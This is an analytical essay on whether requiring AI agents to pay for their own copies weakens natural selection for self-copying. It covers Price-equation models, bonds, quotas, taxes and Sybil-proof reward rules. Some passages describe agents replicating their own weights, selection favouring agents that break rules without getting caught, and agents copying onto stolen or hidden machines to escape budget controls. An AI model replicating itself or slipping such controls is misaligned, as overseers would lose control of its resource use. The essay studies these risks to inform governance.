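# Whether making AI agents pay for their own copies weakens selection for copying

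## Copying, inheritance and selection among AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps, using computing time as it runs commands, edits files and calls other software. Some agents can also start other agents. For example, a coding agent with a long list of bugs may launch a copy of itself to take half the list, and that copy may launch another. If someone else pays for the computing, such as an employer, a cloud provider or a public fund, copying costs the agent nothing, so cost gives it no reason to limit its copies. Agents that copy often may then come to outnumber agents that copy rarely. One proposed remedy is to make each agent pay for its copies out of its own budget. Whether that would work depends on how natural selection operates on software, which can copy itself exactly, almost instantly and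 at very little cost.

An *instance* is one running agent, with its own memory and its own claim on computing resources. Two instances count separately even if the same program runs both. An instance that starts another is the *parent*, and the instance it starts is its *copy*, whether exact or altered. A *lineage* is an instance together with all its descendants.

### What an agent does when it copies itself

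The simplest way for an agent to copy itself is to start another instance of the same model. The agent requests a second session from its host computer and gives the new instance some instructions, perhaps with part of its own notes. Both instances use the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, without copying them.

An agent that can access its own weight file can also copy the file and start a new instance from the copy. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, credits earlier experimenters with showing this. Or the agent can build a successor that differs from it by rewriting the instructions, training a copy further on new data (fine-tuning), or writing code that trains a new model from scratch.

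### Variation, inheritance, unequal reproduction

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance), and different kinds must leave different numbers of successors (unequal reproduction). *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies these conditions to AI and calls the second one "retention".

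Suppose ten agents share a cluster of computers and all do the same work equally well. Five have an instruction to start one copy a day, and the other five to start one every three days. Each copy receives its parent's instruction word for word, and no instance ever stops. After three days there are 40 fast copiers and 10 slow ones. After six days there are 320 and 20, so the fast copiers have grown from half of all instances to 94%.

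The shift disappears if any one condition is missing. If all ten agents had the same instruction, there would be only one kind of agent and nothing to select between. If a coin toss set each copy's instruction, half the new agents would be slow regardless of their parents, and the split would stay at fifty-fifty. If the difference between the two kinds had no effect on copying, their ratio would stay the same.

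The fast agents spread through *selection for copying*, in which inherited traits become more common because they raise the copying rate. Nobody picked these agents for being good at anything. When users launch more instances of an agent because it fixes bugs well, they are selecting for usefulness instead. Much of what Hendrycks describes is closer to the bug-fixing case, with firms adopting the designs that win and imitating their rivals' designs. On his account, one agent imitating another is enough for inheritance, even without reproduction. His argument therefore covers much more than agents that start their own copies.

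The conditions for selection are also easy to meet. Hendrycks finds the same process in web browsers, where Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out. If a population of agents meets these conditions, selection happens, but its speed and direction depend on which traits are associated with leaving more copies in a given environment. That environment includes who pays for a copy.

### Exact and altered copies

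Hendrycks leans on the Price equation, a general accounting identity for how the average of any trait changes from one period to the next. In its usual form it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of instances that one instance leaves at the end of the period (including itself, if it is still running), w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference in the trait between an instance's successors and the instance itself. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures change in transmission, meaning copies that differ from their parents.

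For the ten agents, let z be 1 for a fast copier and 0 for a slow one. Over three days a fast copier leaves 8 instances and a slow one leaves 2, so the mean w̄ is 5, the covariance is 1.5, and the selection term is 0.3. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero. The share of fast copiers should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, which matches the direct count of 40 out of 50.

Exact copying therefore makes the transmission term zero and leaves the selection term unchanged. This matters for reading Hintze's survey of the ways a language model can reproduce, which follows.

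| Way of reproducing | What the copy inherits | Source of new variation | Cost of one copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates, cannot evolve |
| Write out a "genome", a program that trains a new model on its own text | The program text | Slips in writing out the text | Training a small model | Replicates, and selection improves it |
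| Copy the weights with random changes | The weights | Mutations by a program that the weights themselves produce | A file copy | Breaks down, stops mutating, or adapts a little and stalls |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The program text and part of the parent's knowledge | Slips in the output | Billions of tokens of text, days of processor time | Text survives almost exactly, knowledge only in part |
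| Copy the weights, then fine-tune on an inherited body of text | The weights and the text | Changes to the text | One fine-tuning run | Hintze did not test it |

"Cannot evolve" in the top row means that no new kinds appear. In the example, exact copying can increase the fast agents from half the population to nearly all of it, but it will never produce an agent that copies twice a day. Selection among lineages that already differ can be very fast, but it ends once one kind has taken over.

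In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) grants that error-correcting codes could make copying errors negligible in future digital populations. But he argues that this would not help if the original population already contained some individuals bent on multiplying, "because these would then proliferate and eventually dominate."

AI models have produced altered copies that pass on their alterations, but only on a very small scale. Hintze's simplest replicator is a language model of about 1.2 million parameters that writes a 1,791-byte program, which then trains the next model. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. Every error in the others was fatal, since nearly any error in a short program breaks it. Hintze then added about a thousand bytes of comments, which the computer skips, and a harmless error survived there.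 "Ever" became "evs.", and all 20 offspring of that mutant carried the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

Doing the same with a real language model takes a lot of compute. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained models available, teach a fresh model on 2 billion tokens of its own output. That took about two days on a high-end graphics processor, and the child recovered roughly a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard tests. A capable model can copy itself more faithfully, and with less compute, by making an exact copy. Selection may even favor exact copying, as some of Hintze's evolving populations ended up switching off their own mutation. Hintze concludes that large models are not currently on a Darwinian path.

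That conclusion is about weights, but an agent also has instructions, notes from past work and a set of tools. Two instances of one model can have different instructions, and a copy inherits that difference if its parent passes on its instructions and notes. Rewriting a line of instructions takes very little work. This suggests that a population of agents could have a steady supply of new variation while all its weight files stay identical, although Hintze measured no such case, so this remains an inference. Bostrom similarly writes that even when code is copied flawlessly, learning, enhancement and the exchange of mental modules can produce characters that nobody planned.

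### Headcount share and resource share

So far the example has counted instances. One can also count what they hold. A lineage's *headcount share* is the fraction of all instances that belong to it. Its *resource share* is the fraction of all resources that it holds. The same measures apply to a group of lineages, and they are linked in a simple way:

resource share = headcount share × (average holding per instance in the lineage ÷ average holding per instance in the whole population)

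The two are equal when the lineage's average instance is as rich as the population's. Otherwise they differ, and the difference can be large.

If each of the ten agents in the earlier example starts with 100 units of computing, the fast kind and the slow kind each hold 500 units in total. This calculation ignores the resources agents use to run and any they earn, and it assumes that each copy's resources come out of its parent's holding. After six days, the 320 fast instances still hold 500 units, about 1.6 each, while the 20 slow instances hold 25 each. The fast kind therefore has 94% of the instances but 50% of the resources. If an outsider had instead given every new instance 100 units, all 340 would hold the same amount, and the fast kind would have 94% of both the instances and the resources.

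Bostrom comes close to this distinction when he separates two senses of being outcompeted. In one, a kind of agent loses its resources to its rivals and dies out. In the other, it survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but its shares of the population and of the wealth keep shrinking. He assumes that the two shares shrink together, but they need not, since the slow copiers make up 6% of the population and hold half of the wealth. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group thread on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes a similar society. Groups of copies that spend their resources on many busy members may make up most of the population, while a few small groups are extremely rich per member.

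Whether a lineage's share of instances or its share of resources matters more depends on the concern. Votes and equal stipends are allocated per instance, while computing power, and whatever an agent can buy or bargain for with it, depends on resources. A lineage of 320 instances with 1.6 units of resources each may be able to do no more than one of 20 instances with 25 units each, and quite possibly less.

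### The worry about unchecked copying

Bostrom's concern in 2004 was partly about how fast populations could grow. Human populations grow slowly because people want few children and children take years to mature. Uploads (software emulations of particular human brains) and artificial intelligences would face neither limit, and he thought their numbers could double in days or less. No economy grows that fast, and even expansion into space at the speed of light would add resources only as a power of time, while the population grew exponentially. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and left reproduction unrestricted would quickly go bankrupt. Without limits on reproduction, average income would fall until frequent copying became impossible.

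He is more concerned about which agents would survive under such conditions. The fittest might do only repetitive work, or might hand over so many of their mental functions to specialised modules that nobody conscious remained. He proposes changing the fitness function, the rules that determine which traits leave more successors, for instance through taxes and subsidies. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-maker, could sustain this, because any smaller power that tried it would lose ground to rivals that did not.

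In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) extend the argument to politics. They argue that digital minds have an "explosive reproductive potential" and could soon vastly outnumber humans, driving wages down towards the cost of running a machine. If such minds had an equal claim to a basic income, the stipend would have to fall below what a human can live on. If they also had equal votes, they would control the transfers and the law of property. Both harms depend on the number of minds, because basic income and votes are allotted per head. Among other remedies, Shulman and Bostrom mention a bond that parents would post before creating offspring. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of governments and electorates in favour of "whatever is most reproductively fit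 in the very short run."

Hendrycks focuses on agents' character. He expects selection to favour selfish agents, where "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others and implies no intention. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will tend to do better and spread. His evidence comes from animals, firms and ideas. Neither he nor Bostrom had a population of copying agents to observe, so both were forecasting from general principles. The arithmetic of doubling is sound, but it is uncertain how closely real agents would come to resemble the fast copiers in the example.

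The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of the forecast but is less pessimistic about it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted that cheap replication would make Darwinian evolution of values a powerful force again, that uploads would reproduce quickly and that wages would fall. He also expected total wealth to rise and most uploads to value their lives, even when those lives were hard or short. In recent essays he argues that selection on human cultures has grown weak and that the dominant world culture is drifting into habits that cannot sustain it, including falling birth rates. He expects competition among freely multiplying digital minds to bring strong selection back. Strong limits on reproduction would prevent that and leave governments to manage the drift, which he doubts they can do well. A participant in the *Superintelligence* thread raises a different objection,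 that if a society secures abundance by holding its population down, those it never creates get none of it.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree mostly about value. Both expect selection to favour whatever lasts, but Hanson treats lasting as a large part of what makes a culture healthy, while Bostrom thinks a world can be full of things that last and contain nothing worth having. Hanson's diagnosis of cultural drift is contestable and concerns human societies, but his objection is still relevant to the choice of remedy. It is stronger against caps and bans than against a price, because an agent that must pay for its own copies can still make as many as it can afford.

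One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* thread asks whether each lineage of AI agents could be responsible for sustaining its own copies. Another answers that this is already the usual situation in a simple market economy. That may be right, but market economies also involve selection, and a lineage that pays for its own copies may still spread and displace others. It is unclear whether changing who pays would change what is selected.

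## What a parent-funded copying rule requires

Shulman and Bostrom arrive at the idea of charging parents through a thought experiment about humans. Suppose people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Some would make enormous numbers of children they could not support, and a welfare system that guaranteed those children a living would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would then limit how fast people could reproduce, for example by requiring prospective parents to set aside money in advance, as a bond "adequate to meet the needs of offspring".

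Besides keeping the welfare system solvent, Shulman and Bostrom give fairness as a reason. They suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. A limit on digital reproduction should therefore be one that humans would accept for themselves if they could reproduce as easily. Shulman and Bostrom think the bond may pass this test, but that depends on a guess about what humans would agree to in that situation. They also concede that restrictions on digital reproduction would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans as they are now.

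Neither reason concerns selection, so the bond's effect on selection for copying needs a separate argument.

The bond responds to a conflict between two ordinary norms. People may decide for themselves how many children to have, and society supports children whose parents cannot. Both norms work while reproduction is slow. But suppose a public fund divides 340 units of computing a day equally among the fast and slow copiers in the earlier example. Each of the 340 instances gets 1 unit on day six, and by day nine there are 2,600 instances and each gets 0.13. Bostrom and Shulman therefore write that a universal safety net would need rules on digital reproduction in the short run, not just the very long run.

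A society in this position can restrict copying, withdraw the support, or keep both norms and make the parent provide the support. The last option is the *parent-funded copying rule*, under which a new instance's resources must come out of its parent's budget.

### Hardin's argument about families

The biologist Garrett Hardin described the same clash decades earlier in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He argued that human societies could not let people breed freely and also give everyone born an equal claim on common resources.

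1. The world is finite and can support only a finite population, so growth must eventually stop.
2. Herders who share a pasture will overstock it. A herder who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain, about +1, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, about −1. With ten herders, the one who adds the animal comes out 0.9 ahead, although the group gains nothing.
3. A welfare state makes raising children resemble grazing that pasture. Parents choose the number of children, and everyone pays.
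4. If each family depended only on its own resources, and the children of improvident parents starved, overbreeding would punish itself. Parents who had too many children would leave fewer descendants, and the public would have no interest in controlling family size.
5. Appeals to conscience do not help. People who heed them have fewer children than people who ignore them, so conscience dies out, provided that children take after their parents through genes or upbringing.

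Hardin concludes that people must give up the freedom to breed, through "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He does not propose making families depend only on their own resources, and he doubts that they ever did. A parent-funded rule would put AI agents in roughly that position. The closest parallel to such a rule in Hardin's essay is private property, which he accepts as an unjust but tolerable alternative to the common pasture.

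The fourth step is the one that matters for copying, and it depends on two conditions. First, children must inherit the tendency to overbreed. Agents with exact copies of their parents' instructions meet this condition more easily than human families do. Second, instances that run out of resources must stop, because if anyone rescues them, the costs are shared again. Few people would let children starve to discourage their parents, and the same objection would apply to copies that could suffer. A bond partly avoids this problem because the money for a copy's support is set aside before the copy is made.

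Hardin also assumes that a family bears all the burdens its children would otherwise place on other people. Copies that pay for their own computing could still drive up the price of processors or outvote everyone else.

Another difficulty is that the punishment falls only on parents who have more children than they can support. A parent that can support fifty copies will leave more descendants by making fifty than by making two, and it would not be punished for doing so. Hardin's claim that the public would have no interest in family size therefore follows only if the public cares about what it has to pay and not about who makes up the population.

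Hardin's evidence that overbreeding can punish itself is a brief reference to research on birds, and he adds that "men are not birds". His fears about the welfare state also look weaker now. De la Croix and Gosseries (2006), in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*, describe too few births as a recent worry in developed countries, many of which support families generously. Selection among humans may be too slow to show up in a few decades. Agents could have many generations in a week, which makes Hardin's mechanism more plausible for them, but this is an inference from his argument and nobody has observed it.

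### Four versions of the rule

Shulman and Bostrom do not say how long a copy's "needs" last or whether the parent gets its bond back, so "out of its parent's own budget" can describe at least four arrangements.

Under *budget division*, the parent gives the copy any part of what it holds, however small, and keeps the rest. A parent with 100 units that gives away 5 has 95 left.

A *minimum endowment* adds such a limit. The parent must give each copy at least a fixed amount, and a parent that cannot afford this may not copy.

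Under a *refundable bond*, the parent deposits a fixed sum with a custodian. The custodian pays any bills the copy cannot pay, and returns what is left to the parent once the copy has supported itself for an agreed period or has shut down with its debts settled.

Under *continuing liability*, the parent pays nothing in advance but covers any running costs that the copy's earnings don't, for as long as the copy runs. If the copy costs c to run for a day and earns y that day, the parent owes c − y whenever y is less than c.

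The versions differ in who loses when a copy fails. Suppose the minimum endowment and the bond are both 20 units, and an instance costs 1 unit a day to run. The copy earns nothing and runs for 30 days before someone shuts it down.

| Version | Parent commits at the start | Lineage loses if the copy fails | Outsiders lose | Parent's cost if the copy succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget division | 5 (its own choice) | 5 | 25 | 5, which the copy keeps |
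| Minimum endowment | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20, which the copy keeps |
| Refundable bond | 20 | 20 | 10 | The use of 20 units until the refund |
| Continuing liability | 0 | 30 | 0, if the parent can pay | 0 |

Outsiders lose only because somebody keeps the copy running after its money is gone. If the host computer stops every instance when its budget reaches zero, outsiders lose nothing under budget division either. Budget division therefore protects the public only if nobody has a duty to support a copy that has run out of money, or if nobody fulfils that duty.

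Dividing a budget among copies also does little to limit how many there are. In the earlier example, the fast copiers split 500 units among 320 instances, or about 1.6 each. If each copy needed a minimum endowment of 10 units and its parent had to keep at least 10, the 500 units could support at most 50 instances unless those instances earned more.

A bond instead limits the number of copies that don't yet support themselves. Once a copy supports itself, the parent gets its 20 units back, so a parent whose copies usually succeed can keep using the same units to back new copies. It loses only what it could have earned with the units while they were held. If its copies usually fail, it soon has nothing left to post as a bond.

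The size of an adequate bond depends on how long it must support the copy, and this could change the price of a copy from close to nothing to more than most parents own. A human child needs support until it grows up, but a copy has no childhood, and it has no fixed lifespan as long as its hardware is paid for. A copy that can earn its keep from the first minute needs almost no bond. If the bond must be able to support the copy indefinitely, it has to be much larger. When money earns a return r per day, a fund of c/r covers a cost of c per day forever. For a cost of 1 unit a day, that is 100 units at a daily return of 1%, or 1,000 units at 0.1%.

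Continuing liability covers the whole loss in principle, but it lets a parent with no money make copies. Unless someone checks that the parent can pay, it can make a hundred copies, go bankrupt and leave others with the bills. It is also unclear how many generations back liability should extend. If a copy makes a copy of its own and cannot support it, the first parent may have to pay for both. In a footnote on punishment, Hanson mentions a broader arrangement in which every copy of an upload is responsible for what any one of them does, and the family can use insurance to spread the risk.

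### Keeping the accounts

Ye and Tan (2026) have already built budget division for agents that delegate work. In their framework, described in *Agent Contracts*, an agent that delegates a task gives each worker a budget, and the workers' budgets may not add up to more than its own. They tested this on 50 research topics with a researcher, an analyst and a reporter as the workers, and the allocations never exceeded the total. However, one worker with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The system can count the tokens a model call uses only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not the one in progress. The experiment is good evidence that software can enforce the division to within one call. It did not test selection, since the three workers were assigned to a task and did not reproduce.

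Refunds are harder to handle because a worker that seems dead may still have a payment in progress. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two workers sharing a budget for two payments. The first worker makes its payment, and the second sends a payment request but the reply gets lost. After waiting, the controller treats the second worker as dead and refunds its share, which the first worker then spends. The second worker's original request then goes through, so three payments are made from a budget for two.

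The same fault would defeat a refundable bond. A parent could lose contact with a copy, collect the refund and fund a second copy while the first was still running. Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money locked until there is authenticated proof of what happened, or else to write it off for good. The passage of time never counts as proof. At every moment the following must hold:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued

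"Quarantined" covers money whose fate is uncertain. In their tests with crashes, lost messages and repeated requests, quarantining this money kept spending within the budget. For copies, this implies that a custodian should return a bond only on proof that the copy has stopped or can cover its own costs.

Zhu and Wang also don't let agents control their own accounts. An agent may ask to spend, but only trusted software outside it can create credit or approve a refund. This works only if every cost goes through that software. An agent that copies itself onto a stolen or hidden machine pays nothing under any version of the rule. Bostrom and Shulman accept the consequence that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers.

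Whoever administers the rule must also be reliable. In a 1969 reply to Hardin, Beryl Crowe objected that agencies set up to protect a commons tend to fall under the control of the interests they regulate. A bond custodian would face similar pressure from agents or their owners who wanted early refunds and low deposits.

### Quotas, permits, taxes and shared votes

Several other policies would also restrain copying and are easy to confuse with parent funding. They differ in where the money goes and in how they affect the total number of copies.

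A *quota* allows each parent a fixed number of copies, however rich it is. Shulman and Bostrom mention this as an alternative to the bond. A quota limits the number of copies directly but doesn't require parents to provide for them, so a parent with a quota of two can start both copies with nothing and leave the public to support them.

In 1964, the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a tradable quota for human births. Each girl would receive a certificate for, say, 2.2 children, divided into tenths of a child that he called "deci-children". A woman would need ten of these for each child, and could buy more or sell those she did not want. Boulding thought this combined the least social control with the most individual liberty.

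De la Croix and Gosseries turn the proposal into an economic model. The government sets a target of ν children per person and gives each parent ν permits, and a parent surrenders one permit for each birth. A parent who has n children when permits cost g gains g(ν − n) from trading permits, which is a loss if n exceeds ν. The price moves until average fertility equals the target. In the model, cheap permits transfer money to the rich, because poorer parents still have more children and must buy extra permits. If permits are expensive enough, the rich have more children than the poor and the transfer reverses.

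Permits fix the number of births and let the price vary, whereas parent funding lets the number of copies grow for as long as parents can pay for more. But permits do not fix the size of the population. The sociologist David Heer pointed out in 1975 that Boulding's scheme controlled births but not deaths or migration. This omission would matter more for agents, which do not die of old age. Even with a cap on new copies, the number of running instances could rise every year unless enough of them shut down.

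A *copying tax* sets the price of a copy and lets the number of copies vary. Hardin compares taxes to parking meters, which let people park all day but make it increasingly expensive. Hanson would rather allow free copying, but he thinks that politicians under pressure to act should tax uploads and their copies instead of forbidding them, and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He notes that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

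Suppose a parent with 100 units makes one copy at a price of 20. If it pays the 20 to the copy, the lineage still holds 100 units, divided 80 and 20. If it pays the 20 as a tax, the lineage holds 80, and the copy has yet to receive anything. A permit for 20 has the same effect, except that the money goes to another agent instead of the treasury. A tax or permit therefore reduces the lineage's resource share each time it copies, while parent funding alone reduces it only by the small cost of starting the copy. Parent funding is thus a gentler restraint than a tax of the same size, and possibly a weaker one.

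*Vote sharing* would divide a parent's political power among its copies, as a budget would be divided. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes exact duplicates of themselves might have to share their voting power with them. If a parent with one vote made three copies, each of the four would have a quarter of a vote, and the lineage would have no more influence than before. A copy could still get a full vote even if its parent paid for its computing, so a society that allots both income and votes per head would need a rule for each. Shulman and Bostrom also consider limiting the political power of copies that someone has mass-produced illegally, which would reduce the incentive to make them.

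### Hard cases

A useful test of any arrangement is whose budget shrinks if the copy never earns anything. It is not always the parent's budget, even when the copy seems to cover its own costs.

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and lets someone lend a new copy the money for its own hardware. If wages are high enough, the copy may find life worth living even while it repays the loan. If the parent lends the money, the loan satisfies the rule, because the parent has given up money it may never get back. A loan from an outsider that only the copy owes does not satisfy the rule, because the parent can then make copies without risking anything. If the parent guarantees the loan, the arrangement becomes a form of continuing liability. Hanson suggests lending to a copy family as a whole, or refusing loans to any upload if one of its copies has deliberately defaulted. Lending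 to the whole family spreads the loss over the lineage, while the threat of refusal gives its members a reason to discourage one another from defaulting.

A parent may also delete itself after copying. If it first gives all 100 units to a single copy, the lineage has the same number of instances and resources as before, and the result resembles a move or an upgrade more than reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace "obsolete" digital minds very often, so such cases could be common. Budget division and minimum endowments can handle them, but continuing liability cannot, because a parent could start ten copies without funds, give its own money to an eleventh and delete itself, leaving nobody to pay for the ten. To prevent this, the eleventh copy would have to inherit the debt along with the money. A bond avoids the problem up to its value, because the custodian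 already holds the money.

The most familiar case at present is the temporary sub-agent, such as a helper that a coding agent starts to search some files and stops two minutes later. Ye and Tan's budgets suit such helpers well. Nobody can penalise a short-lived worker later, so the system halts any worker that overspends and holds the delegating agent accountable for how it divided the budget. Unspent money returns to a pool for the other workers on the job, so what thrifty helpers save can go to wasteful ones, but the total stays within the original budget.

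The minimum endowment could depend on a copy's planned lifetime, since a two-minute helper doesn't need enough to run for a month. Any extension would require a further payment. Otherwise, agents could avoid the full charge by starting permanent copies as temporary ones and renewing them. Helpers that stop on time and leave no copies matter little for selection, since they add nothing to the next generation.

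The rule fits least well when a company orders the copy. If a company starts a thousand instances of a customer-service agent, no instance is the parent, and the rule as defined does not apply. If the company instead tells one instance to start the others and pays for them, that instance is the parent, but its budget does not shrink. One could make the company responsible instead. Bostrom and Shulman hold that whoever causes a particular instance to exist has a moral obligation to consider its welfare, if it has moral status, and this would include the company. Charging the company would keep the public from paying, but the agent would not pay either, so the charge might do little to weaken selection for agents that attract such orders.

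Even an agent that copies on its own initiative may not have a budget that copying reduces. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $500 and the agent uses part of that to start a copy. If the $500 is a firm limit, the parent then has less to spend on anything else. If the user tops up the account whenever it runs low, the user bears the cost, even though the records show that the parent paid for every copy.

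## Copies paid for by everyone and copies paid for by the parent

An example with two types of agent that differ only in how often they copy shows why it matters who pays. Suppose that twenty equally able instances share 1,000 units of computing a day. Ten are type A, which doubles in number every day, and ten are type B, which never copies. Copies inherit their parent's type, starting a copy costs nothing, and no instance stops running.

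The operator of the computers could divide the supply in two ways. With a *common pool*, every running instance gets an equal share of the 1,000 units each day. With *divided claims*, each of the original twenty instances starts with a claim to 50 units a day, and a parent must give each copy part of its own claim, which is budget division applied to a daily income. In the table, each A parent splits its claim evenly with its copy.

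| Day | A instances | B instances | Common pool: units per instance | Common pool: A's total | Divided claims: units per A instance | Divided claims: A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 33.3 | 667 | 25 | 500 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 800 | 12.5 | 500 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 11.1 | 889 | 6.3 | 500 |
| 4 | 160 | 10 | 5.9 | 941 | 3.1 | 500 |
| 5 | 320 | 10 | 3.0 | 970 | 1.6 | 500 |

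After five days, A has 320 of the 330 instances, or 97%, under both arrangements. With a common pool, A also has 97% of the computing. It gains 470 units, all from B, whose instances drop from 50 units each to 3. With divided claims, each B instance keeps its 50 units.

With the pool, each A instance also drops from 50 units to 3. But the lineage that began with one A instance now has 32 members with about 97 units in total, almost twice what the founder had. So a habit can spread even if it leaves every individual instance worse off.

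The first copy brings the largest gain. If one of the twenty instances copies itself once, its lineage's share of the pool rises from 1/20 to 2/21, or from 50 units to 95. The other nineteen instances lose 2.4 units each. Hardin's herders face the same incentive. If all twenty lineages doubled every day, there would be 640 instances after five days, and each lineage would still have 50 units, now split among 32 instances. No lineage would have gained anything, but any that stopped copying while the others continued would lose units to them.

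The two arrangements also differ in which instances run short. Suppose each instance needs 1 unit a day to keep running. With a common pool, all instances run short on day seven, when 1,290 of them would have to share 1,000 units. This includes B's instances, although they never copied. With divided claims, A's instances run short on day six, when 640 of them share 500 units, and B's instances are unaffected.

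### The common-pool equation

The same result holds for any two copying rates. Let each A instance start copies at a rate of c_A per day and each B instance at c_B, and let p be the fraction of all instances that are type A. The number of A instances grows at the rate c_A. The whole population grows at the average rate, p·c_A + (1 − p)·c_B. A's share grows at the difference between the two:

dp/dt = p × [c_A − p·c_A − (1 − p)·c_B] = p(1 − p)(c_A − c_B)

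A common pool gives each instance the same amount of computing, so p is A's share of the computing as well as its share of the instances. If instances sometimes shut down, c_A and c_B are the copying rates minus the shutdown rates.

If the rates are constant, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of e^((c_A − c_B)t) over t days. When A doubles daily and c_B is zero, c_A is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The ratio goes from 1 to 32 in five days, so A makes up 32/33 of the instances, the same 97% as before.

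The size of the pool does not appear in the equation, so doubling the supply to 2,000 units gives every instance twice as much but does not slow A's spread. The faster copier's share keeps rising as long as the rates differ and both types are present. Even a very rare copier can spread quickly. If one instance and its descendants doubled in number every day among a million instances that never copy, they would make up half the population in about 20 days.

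The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the trait "being type A", and it is largest when the population is evenly split. The equation is the selection term of the Price equation, written for continuous time. It ignores chance, which is reasonable when each type has many instances but not when a type has only one or two.

### Dividing a claim

With divided claims, a parent that has b units and gives x to a copy keeps b − x, so the two together still have b. The total stays the same for any x and any number of copies, including copies of copies. Copying alone, at any rate, therefore doesn't change A's share of the resources, q.

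A's headcount share still follows the common-pool equation. So selection for copying continues if one counts instances, and disappears if one counts resources.

Starting a copy is never quite free, however. Suppose that each time a parent copies, it permanently gives up a fraction k of its claim to pay the operator for the set-up. A's total claim then shrinks at the rate k·c_A and B's at k·c_B, and the same algebra as before gives

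dq/dt = −k·q(1 − q)(c_A − c_B)

This is the common-pool equation with the sign reversed and a factor of k in front. At k = 1%, A's claims fall from 500 units to about 475 after five doublings, or 48.7% of the two types' combined claims. At k = 10%, they fall to 295 units, or 37%. Software is cheap to copy, so k is probably small. In that case, parent funding removes the reward for copying and adds only a small penalty, which makes it close to neutral between fast and slow copiers.

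Both equations leave out what the copies earn. If the copies earn more than they cost, A can still gain resource share from those earnings.

All of this follows from the definitions and assumptions, so it would fail for real agents only if one of the assumptions were false, for instance if a parent could give a copy resources without losing any.

### Posing as several parties

A pool that pays per head is also open to a fraud in which one party pretends to be many and collects many shares. Computer scientists call the false identities "Sybils", and call a rule *Sybil-proof* if nobody can gain by using them. An agent's copies are real, but they raise the same question of whether the agent and its copies together get more than the agent would alone.

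In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) work out which rules pass this test for Bitcoin, a digital currency whose records are kept by a network of independent computers. The owners of these computers, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle by making huge numbers of guesses, or hashes. Whoever solves it adds the next block of transactions to the records and collects a reward. Anyone can open as many accounts as they like, so the network cannot tell ten miners from one miner with ten accounts.

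An allocation rule takes the hash rate of each account, h₁ to hₙ, and sets the share of a one-unit reward that each can expect. Chen and colleagues consider five properties that a designer might want:

- Non-negativity: no miner has to pay in.
- Budget balance: the shares add up to no more than 1, or, in the strong version, to exactly 1.
- Symmetry: shares depend on hash rates and not on whose account it is.
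- Sybil-proofness: if a miner replaces one account with several whose combined hash rate is no higher, the several accounts together can expect no more than the one did.
- Collusion-proofness: miners cannot gain by merging their accounts and dividing the proceeds.

Bitcoin's rule is proportional, so account i can expect a share h_i / (h₁ + … + hₙ) of the reward, where h_i is its hash rate. These shares are never negative, add up to 1, and don't depend on the accounts' names. A miner with 50 of the network's 1,000 hashes per second can expect 5% of the reward. If the miner splits this capacity evenly over 32 accounts, each can expect 0.16%, and together they can still expect 5%. If the split wastes some capacity and leaves only 48 hashes per second, the share falls to 48/998, or 4.8%. The miner's total share is 1 − (others' hashes) / (others' hashes + own hashes). This doesn't depend on the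 number of accounts, so neither splitting nor merging them gains anything.

An equal share for every account has all of these properties except Sybil-proofness. The owner of one of twenty accounts can expect 5% of the reward, but an owner who turns that account into 32 holds 32 of 51 accounts and can expect 63%.

A compromise between the two rules does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rule that pays in proportion to the square root of the hash rate, which favours small miners. Suppose two miners have 16 hashes each and so get half the reward each. If one of them splits into sixteen accounts of 1 hash, its share rises to 16/20, or 80%. Paying in proportion to the square of the hash rate rewards merging instead. This rule is Sybil-proof, since splitting loses money, but two of twenty equal miners could raise their joint share from 10% to 18% by merging. An operator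 who used it to discourage copying among agents would therefore give them a reason to combine their budgets into a few very large instances.

Chen and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is the only one that is symmetric, pays out the whole reward, and gives miners no reason to split or merge. Their proof starts with every miner split into accounts of 1 hash each. If there are 1,000 such accounts, the rule must pay each exactly 1/1,000 of the reward, because it is symmetric and pays out the whole reward. If one miner then merges their 50 accounts, the merged account must receive exactly 50/1,000. If it received more, the 50 separate accounts would gain by merging, and if it received less, the miner would gain by splitting again. The same reasoning applies as the other miners merge their accounts, one miner at a time.

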